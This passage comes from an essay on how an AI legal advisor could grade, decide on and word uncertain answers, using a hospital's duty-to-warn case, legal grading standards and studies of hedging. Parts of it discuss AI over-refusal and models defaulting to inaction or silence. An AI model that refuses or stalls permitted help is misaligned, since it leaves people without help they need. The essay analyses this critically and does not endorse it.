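Two opposing positions can both have substantial authority, because that test compares the weight of the sources rather than predicting which side would win. For a word like "imminent", an advisor could tell the manager that the narrow and wide readings both have substantial support, and then say separately which one it thinks is more likely to prevail.

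The level a position reaches also affects whether the preparer is penalized. Substantial authority is normally enough to avoid the penalty. A position with only a reasonable basis must also be adequately disclosed on the return. A tax shelter has to reach "more likely than not", with or without disclosure. A hospital could borrow the disclosure requirement by letting the manager act on the less certain reading if they write down which reading they used and report it to the hospital's lawyer in the morning.

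Tax advisers may not count the chance that a return will escape audit, which the regulations make "not relevant" to any of the three lower levels. If they could, low audit rates would make almost any position look safe. UK lawyers also leave the chance of a challenge out of the legal grade, but they do report it to the minister as something to weigh.

An AI advisor should probably follow the US rule when it grades a reading. It is harder to say whether it should mention enforcement at all. A manager who is terrified of a federal penalty may need to hear about the regulator's public statement on good-faith beliefs. But an advisor that routinely told people they were unlikely to get caught would be helping them break rules.

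Under the tax rules, a conclusion in a textbook or a professional's opinion does not count as support, although the statutes and cases behind it do. A source that explains how the law applies to the facts counts for more than one that only states a result. By the same standard, an AI advisor's confidence would not count as support, and the manager would need to see the paragraph the advisor relied on.

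### The best view or a defensible one

Besides grading how strong a position is, a lawyer must decide which position to put forward. It could be the reading they believe is correct, or a defensible argument for what the client already wants to do.

The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gives legal advice that is controlling within the executive branch. Its *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) officially commits its lawyers to giving their "best understanding of what the law requires" rather than "an advocate's defense" of the government's plan. One reason is that courts are unlikely to settle many of the questions OLC receives, so its answer may be the last word. Its lawyers should address the significant arguments on all sides and, if they find a plan unlawful, suggest lawful alternatives where possible. When they have had little time, they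 should say so and add that a more thorough review wasn't possible.

This standard grew out of reforms after the Watergate scandal. It drew new attention after the office's now-notorious 2002 memo on the federal law against torture. Nineteen of the office's former lawyers responded with a statement of principles that rejected "merely plausible legal arguments".

Bauer (2018), who was White House Counsel under President Obama, argues in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* that the best view is the wrong standard in a national security crisis. He doubts that a hard question always has a best answer, and where it does, that answer may be only slightly better than the others. Lawyers who disagree about it may in fact disagree about policy. Yet once someone has labelled one reading "best", a president who chooses another suffers politically, even if the other reading is reasonable. Bauer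 would have lawyers develop reasonable positions in good faith, and would require the government to publish its legal reasoning and the process behind it. He accepts that some actions have no defensible basis, and he would keep the best-view standard for most of the office's work.

Bauer's evidence comes mainly from two episodes. In 1940 the United States gave Britain destroyers in exchange for military bases, and in 1962 it put a naval quarantine around Cuba. In both cases, lawyers worked towards a conclusion that policymakers wanted, and the results are now mostly well regarded. Bauer thinks that pretending to give their best view of the law made the lawyers less honest. Attorney General Robert Jackson called his legal case for the destroyer deal "clear" and "plain", but Bauer considers it preposterous.

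In *What About When the Best View Is The Best View?*, Fonzone and Remus (2018), who both also served in the Obama White House, agree that a president may depart from the best view, and doubt that its supporters ever claimed otherwise. But they reject the idea that lawyers should avoid working out the best view or telling the president what it is. More aggressive positions carry larger risks, such as defeat in court, a fight with Congress or lost credibility. A president can't judge whether a policy is worth those risks without knowing how far it strays from the best reading. Keeping quiet also offers little protection, because courts, allies and law professors will form their own opinions.

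Fonzone and Remus also criticise Bauer's choice of cases. The destroyers and the quarantine turned out well, but the torture memo and the Iran–Contra affair did not. Cases in which a lawyer talked a president out of something foolish rarely become public, so any collection of famous episodes will include few of them. Fonzone and Remus admit that they haven't done a systematic study and that their own quick survey had mixed results. The best-view model doesn't guarantee good advice either, since the torture memo came out of almost exactly the procedure that the model recommends.

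A British example in Bauer's article is closer to the night manager's position. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the armed forces and the civil service asked Attorney General Peter Goldsmith for a yes or no on whether the war would be lawful, because their people could be personally liable. Goldsmith had told the prime minister that getting a second United Nations resolution would be safer. He later testified that the armed forces and the civil service "deserved more" than hearing that there was a reasonable case, so he felt he had to give them a clear answer. That answer left out the doubt he had expressed to the prime minister.

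For an AI advisor, Fonzone and Remus's argument is stronger than Bauer's. Bauer's proposal depends on a decision-maker with the authority to set policy and a public that can examine the reasoning afterwards, and the manager has neither. But Bauer's point about answers that are only barely the best still applies. If the advisor thinks the wide reading is slightly stronger, it should say "slightly", because "the best reading" alone sounds much firmer.

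### What an AI advisor could copy

An AI advisor can easily adopt much of this. It can say which reading it thinks is stronger and how strong that reading is, and if it mentions the chance of enforcement, it can do so separately. It can also look for a safer version of the plan, as lawyers do for ministers. For example, the manager might tell the target about the threat without revealing the patient's diagnosis, which would limit the harm to privacy if the wider reading turned out to be wrong. The advisor can also attach a warning to a rushed answer, as the Office of Legal Counsel does. Because a model may need only seconds to read a paragraph, its warning should say what it hasn't read, such as the state's law on the duty to warn.

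The percentage bands are harder for an AI advisor to copy honestly. Clients more or less know that a lawyer's "30–50 per cent" is a professional judgement. The same figure from a model looks like a measurement, but neither it nor a split in the model's repeated answers is one until someone has checked it against real outcomes. AI advisors may have an advantage here, because developers can test them on thousands of decided questions, which no ministry does with its lawyers. Until developers have done so, plain words are safer, although readers also disagree about what words like "probably" mean.

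The test of a tenable argument would be a poor threshold for an AI advisor, because the advisor would say yes to nearly everything. Lawyers rarely find no respectable argument for a position, and the 2015 note called such cases "highly exceptional". Bauer observes that a resourceful lawyer can nearly always make a credible case. A language model can write a fluent defence of almost any reading in seconds.

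An AI advisor can't copy the accountability behind these grades. "Tenable" means something because a lawyer who puts a hopeless argument to a court risks their career. The tax levels are backed by penalties. A preparer who knew or should have known that an unreasonable position understated the tax can owe $1,000 or half the income from that return, whichever is greater, and more if the conduct was reckless. A model has no licence to lose and pays no penalty, so when it says a lawyer could properly defend the wider reading of "imminent", it is only predicting a professional judgement. A hospital could recover some of that accountability by having its lawyer grade the most common kinds of threat in advance. The advisor could then give the manager the lawyer's grade, with the lawyer's name and the date, and say whether the current facts fit it.

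## Choosing whether to answer, ask, refer or decline

The night manager can't decide what to do just from how likely the wider reading of "imminent" is to be right. A 60 per cent chance may be plenty for one act and far too low for another, because some mistakes can do much more harm than others. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple way to combine the odds with the harms. The method is general and comes from outside research on AI advisors.

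### The threshold for acting

Let p be the chance that the rule permits the act. Let A be the loss if the manager acts and the rule forbids it, and B the loss if the manager holds back and the rule permitted it. A correct choice counts as no loss. The expected loss of each option is the size of the possible mistake multiplied by its chance:

- acting: (1 − p) × A
- holding back: p × B

Acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)A is less than pB, which rearranges to

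p > A / (A + B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.6, that a wrongful warning causes a loss of 1 unit and that a wrongful silence causes a loss of 4. The threshold is 0.2, and p is well above it. Warning has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and silence has an expected loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the manager should warn.

The threshold also determines how precisely the advisor needs to estimate p. With these losses, the advice is the same for every p above 0.2, so the advisor doesn't need to work out whether the wider reading has a 50 or a 70 per cent chance of being correct.

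The same p can support opposite advice. Suppose the manager wants to tell the patient's employer, who can do little to stop an attack but could fire the patient. A might then be 4 and B only 1, which puts the threshold at 0.8. If p is still 0.6, it falls below the threshold and the manager should keep quiet.

### When a question is worth the delay

Before answering, the advisor could ask for a missing fact. At best, the answer would settle whether the rule permits the warning, and the manager would then choose correctly either way. Asking would avoid the expected loss of 0.4 from warning now, so it is worthwhile only if the expected loss from the delay is less than 0.4. The 2.4 for silence is irrelevant here because, on these numbers, a manager who couldn't ask would give the warning.

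Few questions remove all uncertainty, and even an informative answer may not change the decision. Suppose the advisor asks for the patient's exact words, and the nurse's answer is equally likely to raise p to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. Both figures are above 0.2, so the manager would warn in either case and the question has no value for this decision.

A question can be worth the delay if some answer could take p below the threshold. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the answer lowers p to 0.1, and otherwise it raises p to 0.85. The manager would stay silent in the first case and warn in the second. Asking reduces the expected loss from 0.4 to about 0.23, so it is worthwhile if the delay adds no more than about 0.17 to the expected loss.

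The same calculation applies to referral. If the hospital's lawyer could settle the matter but has only a one-in-four chance of calling back in time, waiting for the call saves a quarter of 0.4, or 0.1, before the manager subtracts the harm from waiting. That harm rises unevenly, since a ten-minute delay may hardly matter while the patient is still in the building but matter a great deal once he has left.

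An advisor that declines to answer still affects the outcome, because the manager has to decide without its advice. If a refusal leads the manager to say nothing, the expected loss is 2.4, six times that of warning. Declining makes sense when the advisor's answer would be worse than none, for example because it can't find the rule's current text, or when someone wants help causing plainly unlawful harm.

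### What the numbers leave out

The formula takes p as given and includes all other uncertainty in A and B. B includes the factual uncertainty about whether the patient means what he said. If state law requires a warning, B must also include the breach of that duty.

A single loss figure doesn't show who suffers the loss. The patient loses his privacy, the target may lose his life, and the manager may lose a job. The formula also covers only one night. An advisor that gives the same answer in a thousand hospitals is in effect setting a policy, and patients who hear about it may stop confiding in staff. That harm belongs in A, but no individual manager would think to include it.

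The formula's least obvious omission is the harm that can follow when silence turns out to be lawful. If the narrow reading is correct and the manager says nothing, the formula gives a loss of zero even if the patient attacks his target on Saturday, because the manager obeyed the rule.

That is strange, but it helps answer an objection many lawyers would raise, that the calculation lets large enough benefits outweigh a legal prohibition. The law doesn't allow the manager to disclose a patient's secrets whenever the benefits exceed A, and neither does the formula. When p is zero, no value of B can justify acting, because B counts only when the rule permits the act. A version that counted the attack as a loss on both readings would recommend breaking a clear rule if the danger were bad enough. Someone might defend that on moral grounds, but it would no longer be advice about what the rule allows.

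The objection is much stronger when p is small but not zero. If B is 99 and A is 1, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and nearly any argument a clever lawyer could make would clear it. The UK's test of a tenable argument has the same weakness. So the advisor needs a floor, which someone has to choose because the formula can't supply it. The advisor should run the comparison only for readings with real support in the text and in legal practice, and for some prohibitions, such as the one on torture, it shouldn't run the comparison at all.

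Another objection is that by setting B at four times A, the advisor decides for the manager how much a patient's privacy matters against a stranger's safety. The advisor can avoid this by reporting the break-even point. At p = 0.6, warning is better unless a wrongful warning would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful silence (0.6 divided by 0.4). The manager can judge that without putting a number on either harm.

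This only partly answers the objection, because the manager has no special right to set the losses either. The losses fall mostly on the patient and the target, who aren't part of the conversation. A hospital could do better if its lawyers and clinicians agreed on rough ratios for common situations in advance, so that nobody has to invent them when time is short.

### Steps between yes and no

The formula compares only warning and silence. The manager has other choices, and the advisor should look for them before mentioning odds.

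Sometimes an act is lawful however the rule is read. The privacy rule lets staff use a patient's information to treat him, so a psychiatrist on duty can reassess the man whatever "imminent" means. Staff can also ask him to authorise a call to the person he named, and if he signs, they don't need to rely on the paragraph on threats. Either step may reveal whether he is serious, but he may refuse to wait for a psychiatrist, and asking for his signature tells him that staff are considering a warning.

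Finding the target's phone number and drafting a two-sentence message are easy to undo because they disclose nothing, and they shorten the delay if the manager decides to call. The manager can't take back a warning but can still give one later, which is a reason to wait a little even when warning has the lower expected loss. That reason disappears once the patient could reach his target before the phone call does.

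The manager can also act while the referral proceeds. The manager can leave the lawyer a message with the question and a warning that the hospital will alert the target if nobody has called back by 2.20, which limits the wait. Or the manager can split the decision, giving the target the bare warning now and leaving the lawyer to decide in the morning whether the hospital may tell anyone else or say more.

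### Rules that say what to do in doubt

Some rules set out in advance what a person should do when doubt remains. An advisor should look for such a rule early, because it may make the calculation unnecessary.

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. With this presumption, the states that wrote the treaty set the losses in the formula. They ranked killing a civilian as far worse than sparing a fighter, and a soldier at a checkpoint may not substitute a different ranking.

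The article doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption covers only substantial doubt that remains after a proper assessment and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The United States has never ratified the protocol, so an advisor would have to know whose forces it was advising.

The presumption in Article 50(1) is also mainly about factual uncertainty over who the person is. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers have long argued about whether a civilian who drives an ammunition truck towards the front does so. The presumption doesn't obviously help here, because everyone agrees that the driver is a civilian and the dispute is over what "direct part" means. An advisor that cited it for every kind of doubt would be applying it too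 broadly.

Under a US aviation regulation, 14 CFR 91.3(b), the pilot in command may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations to the extent needed to meet an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The regulator can ask for a written report afterwards. A pilot with smoke in the cabin therefore has to judge whether this is an emergency and how much deviation it calls for, not whether an altitude rule forbids the descent. The pilot can usually judge both better than someone reading the regulations could. An AI advisor asked about the altitude rule at that moment should point to the pilot's authority to deviate and leave the rule's exact meaning for the report.

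Good-faith protections are weaker because most of them limit the punishment for an honest mistake without giving guidance on what to do. The health privacy rule's presumption of good faith reduces the manager's own share of A, but not the patient's loss of privacy. Some protections do give guidance. Under section 43.92 of California's Civil Code, a psychotherapist faced with a serious threat of violence against an identifiable victim isn't liable for damages if they make reasonable efforts to alert both the victim and the police. A therapist who is unsure what the duty to protect requires therefore knows one way to satisfy it. But the section applies only to psychotherapists in California, so it doesn't help a night manager in Ohio.

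An official comment on a rule can also remove doubt. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states adapt for their own lawyers. One rule lets a lawyer reveal a client's secrets to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury. Under the official comment, quoted in *Legal Ethics and Emergency Lawyering* (Mogill, 2020), that phrase covers harm that will happen imminently and "a present and substantial threat" of later harm unless the lawyer acts. A credible threat for the weekend easily fits that wording. The ABA comment does not bind hospitals, but a similar sentence in the privacy rule would remove most of the manager's doubt.

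### Helping beyond one's competence

ABA Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, but its third comment makes an exception for emergencies. The comment, as given in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence*, allows a lawyer without the usual skill to give advice or assistance in an emergency if it would be impractical to refer the matter to another lawyer or consult one. The help must be "limited to that reasonably necessary in the circumstances" because ill-considered action in an emergency can damage the client's interests.

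This comes close to describing what a general-purpose model should do for the night manager. It should help because the lawyer isn't answering, but only with tonight's decision about a warning, and not with whether the hospital should discharge the patient or what its liability might be. The exception ends if the lawyer picks up. However, the comment only relaxes a standard for people who already hold a licence. A developer can use the same idea but can't treat the comment as permission for a model to give legal advice.

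Brescia (2021), in *Ethics in Pandemics*, considers the Model Rules' guidance on emergencies limited. Mogill, who teaches legal ethics in Michigan, tries to derive more from it. He wrote early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when defence lawyers wanted to get clients out of jails where the virus was spreading but couldn't safely visit them. Filing a motion without the client's approval would normally be improper. Mogill thought it was justified, for these reasons:

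- the danger to the client was real and required prompt action;
- the client had no meaningful way to express a wish in time;
- the lawyer could correct any factual errors later;
- the client would very probably have agreed;
- the lawyer intruded on the client's decision as little as possible.

The third and fifth reasons apply well to an AI advisor, and they support the limited, correctable steps described above. The second and fourth mostly don't apply, because the manager is present and can decide. If the advisor guessed what the manager would want, it would be taking over a decision it could leave to the manager.

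Mogill adds in a note that the lawyer must not have caused the emergency. Hospitals could heed the same condition. If a hospital stops paying for an on-call lawyer because it has bought a chatbot, it will have no lawyer to call at night by its own choice, and the case for letting the chatbot exceed its competence becomes much weaker.

### What legal experts wanted from a model in 2023

*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this choice, drew on seven online workshops with 20 legal experts in August 2023. The researchers had collected 33 realistic questions on matters such as family law, housing and employment from a Reddit legal advice forum and one team member's legal practice. Each expert picked two to four questions and chose among seven types of reply, which ranged from a content warning or a refusal, through supplying information without an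 opinion, to recommending an action.

The experts generally preferred replies that gave information and were wary of definitive legal judgements. They wanted the model to help people work out what to ask, and to ask follow-up questions that drew out the facts. Some of their reasons had little to do with accuracy. US states prohibit unlicensed people from giving legal advice. California, for example, lets paralegals provide information but not advice. The experts also worried about confidentiality and about who would be liable for a wrong answer.

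Quoting the paragraph on threats isn't enough for the night manager, who would still have to work out what "imminent" means. But the experts also named considerations that favour a fuller answer here. Several thought the reply should depend on what the person can actually do, since a recommendation that assumes resources they don't have serves them badly. "Consult a lawyer" does this when the lawyer isn't answering. One expert suggested giving more detailed advice to sophisticated users, who are less likely to misread it.

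Cheong and colleagues' evidence covers the opinions of a small group of professionals at one moment. The sample replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to refuse detailed advice, so the researchers had to use prompting tricks to write some of the bolder samples. They assumed lay users of a general chatbot, whereas a hospital manager or a police officer asks as part of a job and has an employer who can set up the tool. Lawyers who have since worked with much stronger models might set different limits on what a chatbot should answer.

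### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers now publish their own guidance on this choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and it is the final authority on those intentions. The version introduced in January 2026 says that refusing has real downsides, even when it is justified. It lists needless caveats and refusals that cite unlikely harms among the faults of an over-cautious model. Claude should weigh how probable, severe and reversible a harm would be, all of which go into A and B. If Claude won't help with something, it should tell users so that they can look elsewhere. When life is at risk, it should at least point them to emergency services or basic safety information.

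OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version, including "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which is nearly the distinction the workshop experts made. That was a developer-level rule, and the October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explains that developers can explicitly override such defaults. A company building a tool for hospitals could therefore switch the rule off, but the manager typing the question could not.

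The February list ranks expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions lower, as guidelines, which even hints in the conversation can override. For example, a request to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. This gives warnings about doubt too little protection, because a manager who types "yes or no, quickly" might count as having waived the warning without knowing that the answer was uncertain.

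On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that bears on who sets the losses. Under that passage, the model may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". Giving the manager a break-even point fits that instruction better than telling the manager to warn.

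The two documents differ most in method. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. When advice is rushed, rules let a hospital predict how the advisor will respond. Judgement works better in cases no rule covers, although two managers may then get different responses. The contrast is partial, because the new Model Spec also asks for judgement about what people intend, and the constitution contains some firm limits.

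Neither approach removes the difficulty of the night manager's case. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict. That is sensible for a model that might otherwise delete files or send emails. An advisor that applied this default to its answers would stay silent, which is the 2.4 option. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about hard cases.

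Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution may therefore not apply to a specialised model that a hospital or an army buys.

Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published specifications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's document and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's, but the documents differ, so the scores don't rank the models. GPT-4.1 scored lower on a few important rules, including the one on regulated advice. Both models are now old and both companies have since rewritten their documents, but OpenAI still acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). A hospital therefore has to test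 its advisor on questions like the manager's to find out whether it will answer, ask or refuse at two in the morning.

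## Wording the reply so that the doubt is understood

Suppose the advisor recommends warning the target and judges the wider reading of "imminent" to be slightly stronger. It has to explain this to the night manager in a few sentences. Its wording may not match its confidence, the manager may misunderstand the wording, or both.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of confidence that ought to agree. Internal confidence is a quantity inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to an answer or the share of repeated runs that produce it. Verbalised confidence is what the model writes, such as "probably" or "73%". Perceived confidence is how confident a reader thinks the model is, based on what it writes. They found that the three did not correspond in any simple way.

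To measure perceived confidence, the researchers had native speakers of seven languages read answers containing hedges and mark the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. Each person's range was on average 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, and some readers of the same answer gave ranges that didn't overlap. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers thought the weakest hedges expressed more confidence, and Japanese speakers thought the strongest ones expressed less. A model had written the hedges separately in each language, so part of this difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a translated "probably" will convey the same confidence as the original.

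### What "likely" means to a reader

Most research on probability words comes from climate science and intelligence work, where organisations publish fixed scales. In reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a chance above 66 per cent and "very likely" a chance above 90 per cent. The psychologist Budescu (2016), who has studied how readers understand these reports, writes that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, interpret those words very differently, and underestimate how much other people's interpretations differ from their own.

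In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues gave one group IPCC sentences that expressed probabilities only in words, and another group the same sentences with the numbers in brackets. The study covered 24 countries and 17 languages and, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma, had more than 10,000 participants. People took the words to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and adding the numbers brought their interpretations nearer to the intended meaning.

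Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the idea again with 924 people, using statements from US intelligence reports. They scored how much each reader's range overlapped the official one. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 per cent and a reader thinks it means 1 to 15, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, a score of 53 per cent. The average score was 32 per cent with no guidance and 66 per cent with the numbers in brackets. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the word helped much. In an earlier study by Budescu's group, readers opened such a table only one time in eight.

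So even a careful glossary is probably of little use if the hospital puts it behind a link. Any number should appear next to the word it explains. But the advisor often has no number that anyone has checked, as with the legal probability bands. If the hospital's lawyer has graded this kind of threat in advance, the advisor can put that grade in brackets. If not, it can compare the two readings ("slightly stronger than") without giving a figure, though this is somewhat vague.

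These experiments tested whether readers recovered the intended number, not whether they made better decisions. They also concerned events rather than the meaning of rules. "A 70 per cent chance of flooding" has an obvious meaning, but "70 per cent likely to be lawful" could mean that a court would probably agree, that most lawyers would, or that 70 per cent of the model's runs reached that conclusion. An advisor that gives a figure has to say which of these it means.

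### Disliking the doubt or the advisor

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguishes an advisor who seems unconfident from advice that is itself uncertain. Developers might overlook this distinction if they worry that people will reject an advisor that admits doubt. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They thought less of advisors who were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they didn't mark advisors down for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another.

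Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes one exception, which is that participants disliked it when confident-seeming advisors added "probably". When they had to choose between advisors, most leaned towards the ones who included the uncertainty.

This is a reason to tell the night manager "the wider reading is slightly stronger than the narrow one" rather than "I'm not sure whether you can warn him". Both admit doubt, but the first sounds like it comes from someone who knows the rule and where it is unclear.

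Expressing doubt in this way may also make people defer more. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) put confidence intervals around advisors' numerical estimates. In all but one of the studies, participants were at least somewhat more likely to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant. This helps if the advice is good, but if the advisor has misread the rule, a neat statement of doubt could make the mistake more persuasive. The finding is also about forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong, whereas nobody may ever rule on the manager's reading of "imminent".

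### "I'm not sure, but…"

The best-known experiment on hedges from a language model, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest because its answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. It gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. By design, the system answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw the answers unchanged. For two other groups, half the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

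| What people saw | Correct where the system was right | Correct where the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Hedging helped people resist the system's wrong answers, but people who had never seen the system did even better. Across all eight questions, only the first-person hedge produced a statistically significant increase in accuracy. That hedge also made people less willing to use the system again.

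Hedging a correct answer lowers people's accuracy, an effect the group averages don't show. When the system was right, people who saw impersonal hedges were accurate 94.8 per cent of the time on unhedged answers and 83.1 per cent on hedged ones. When it was wrong, hedging raised their accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent. Whether hedging helps overall therefore depends on how often the hedged answers are actually doubtful.

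Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. They treat the answers as a secondary result, but for legal advice it is the study's most useful one. People who saw the impersonal hedge more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5 per cent, against 41.3 per cent of those who saw the first-person hedge, "I'm not sure"). Those who saw the first-person hedge more often blamed the system's own limits (20.7 against 7.4 per cent). A few people in both groups thought the system was hedging to avoid liability.

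So whether a hedge is personal or impersonal gives the reader a weak hint about where the doubt lies. The doubt about "imminent" comes from the rule, and a better model wouldn't remove it, so the advisor should phrase it impersonally. It should use "I" only for gaps in its own knowledge, such as a state law it hasn't read. But the impersonal hedge did less to protect people from wrong answers. Naming the disputed word might make up for that, but this experiment didn't test a hedge that specific.

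Kim and colleagues also warn that the first person could strengthen a claim of confidence as well as an admission of doubt. But a 2024 paper in the journal *Cognition*, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*, reports the opposite for claims of confidence.

Small changes in the wording of a hedge can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a trivia answer when it was introduced with different phrases. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" led to reliance 4 per cent of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 per cent, and "It's most likely" 84 per cent, the same as "I am sure it's". Hardly any of the phrases fell between 10 and 50 per cent. The figures are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact values are imprecise. But the gap in the middle is a problem for an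 advisor who wants to say "slightly more likely than not", because readers may take most hedges to mean either "ignore this" or "go ahead".

### Whether the model picks the right word

Everything so far assumes that the model chooses a hedge that fits. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this step in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. Each model received 100 probabilities, as if from a forecasting program, and chose one phrase from a fixed list for the likelihood of the event ("exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain") and another for the uncertainty of the forecast ("completely uncertain" to "completely certain"). Numbers centered on 0.6 mean that the event is fairly likely, and the more widely they are scattered, the less certain the forecast is.

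The researchers scored each model's calibration from 0 to 1, based on whether its stronger words went with higher numbers, and deducted points for words it never used. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its choices also stayed close to published expert scales. On uncertainty it scored 0.37, and no model passed 0.40. Another way of measuring spread raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. All nine models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. Giving them the summary figures directly didn't help, so they seem to have trouble turning a known number into words.

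GPT-5.4 also chose the same words every time it was given the same input, so a hospital that checked its advisor only by repeating the question would find nothing wrong.

The advisor faces the same two-part task. It might judge the wider reading slightly stronger after reading a dozen court decisions, or after reading one paragraph and guessing. The manager is unlikely to learn which from a phrase like "somewhat certain". The advisor would do better to state the basis for its judgment, for example that it has read the federal paragraph and no cases, because the manager can understand that without a scale.

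A model's hedges might still be useful if each one always reflected the same internal confidence, even if people use words like "probably" differently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge a model used, they measured how often its repeated answers agreed with the hedged sentence. They then checked whether that figure predicted the model's confidence the next time it used the same hedge.

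With GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 11 percentage points on questions of the same kind and 26 points on questions of a different kind. The errors were smaller with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 8 and 12 points, but the order of its hedges by strength changed noticeably between sets of questions. A vendor that has checked what "probably" means in its model's answers to tax questions should check again before selling the model to hospitals.

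Asking a model for a percentage does not solve the problem. Across 23 versions of small and medium-sized open models, Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the measures they compared on multiple-choice questions. The models tended to give multiples of five, and sometimes stated a confidence below 25 per cent on questions with four options, even though random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The models' internal probabilities did best on these questions but lost that advantage when the models wrote free-form answers, which are what a manager would see.

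Telling a model to hedge when it is uncertain helps somewhat. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, found that this instruction cut the average gap between GPT-5-mini's worded confidence and its accuracy from 48 to 34 points on one hard set of factual questions. A gap of 34 points is still too wide for anyone to rely on a single adverb, though tuning a model to hedge faithfully can reduce the gap further.

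### Where on the screen the doubt appears

An advisor can also show doubt graphically, and can attach it to the whole answer or to particular parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that showing doubt in more detail doesn't always make people more careful.

They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty, and the rest saw one of three displays:

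- a bar with one score for the whole answer;
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each;
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word.

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0 per cent of the time compared with 67.4 per cent with no display. The argument diagram did not change how often people agreed, but it made them check less. They clicked on a source for 31.8 per cent of questions and searched the web for 24.7 per cent, compared with 55.7 and 34.2 per cent with no display. Both the bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

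Word shading, which marks words the model nearly replaced with others, would probably be useless for the manager's question and possibly harmful. A model quoting the regulation would give "imminent" a very high probability after "serious and", so the one word lawyers could argue over would be unshaded.

The diagram seems closer to what a lawyer would want, since it could show the narrow reading beside the wide one. But people who saw it checked less, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest this was because they felt able to judge the answer from the diagram alone. Fewer web searches may not hurt a manager who can't reach a lawyer. However, if the diagram also makes going back to the nurse feel unnecessary, the manager may skip the one check that takes two minutes and could change the answer.

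The three displays differed in both format and level of detail, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the detail or the format. The researchers varied the format deliberately, because each kind of score comes from a different technique and suits a different picture.

### Plain language that hides the doubt

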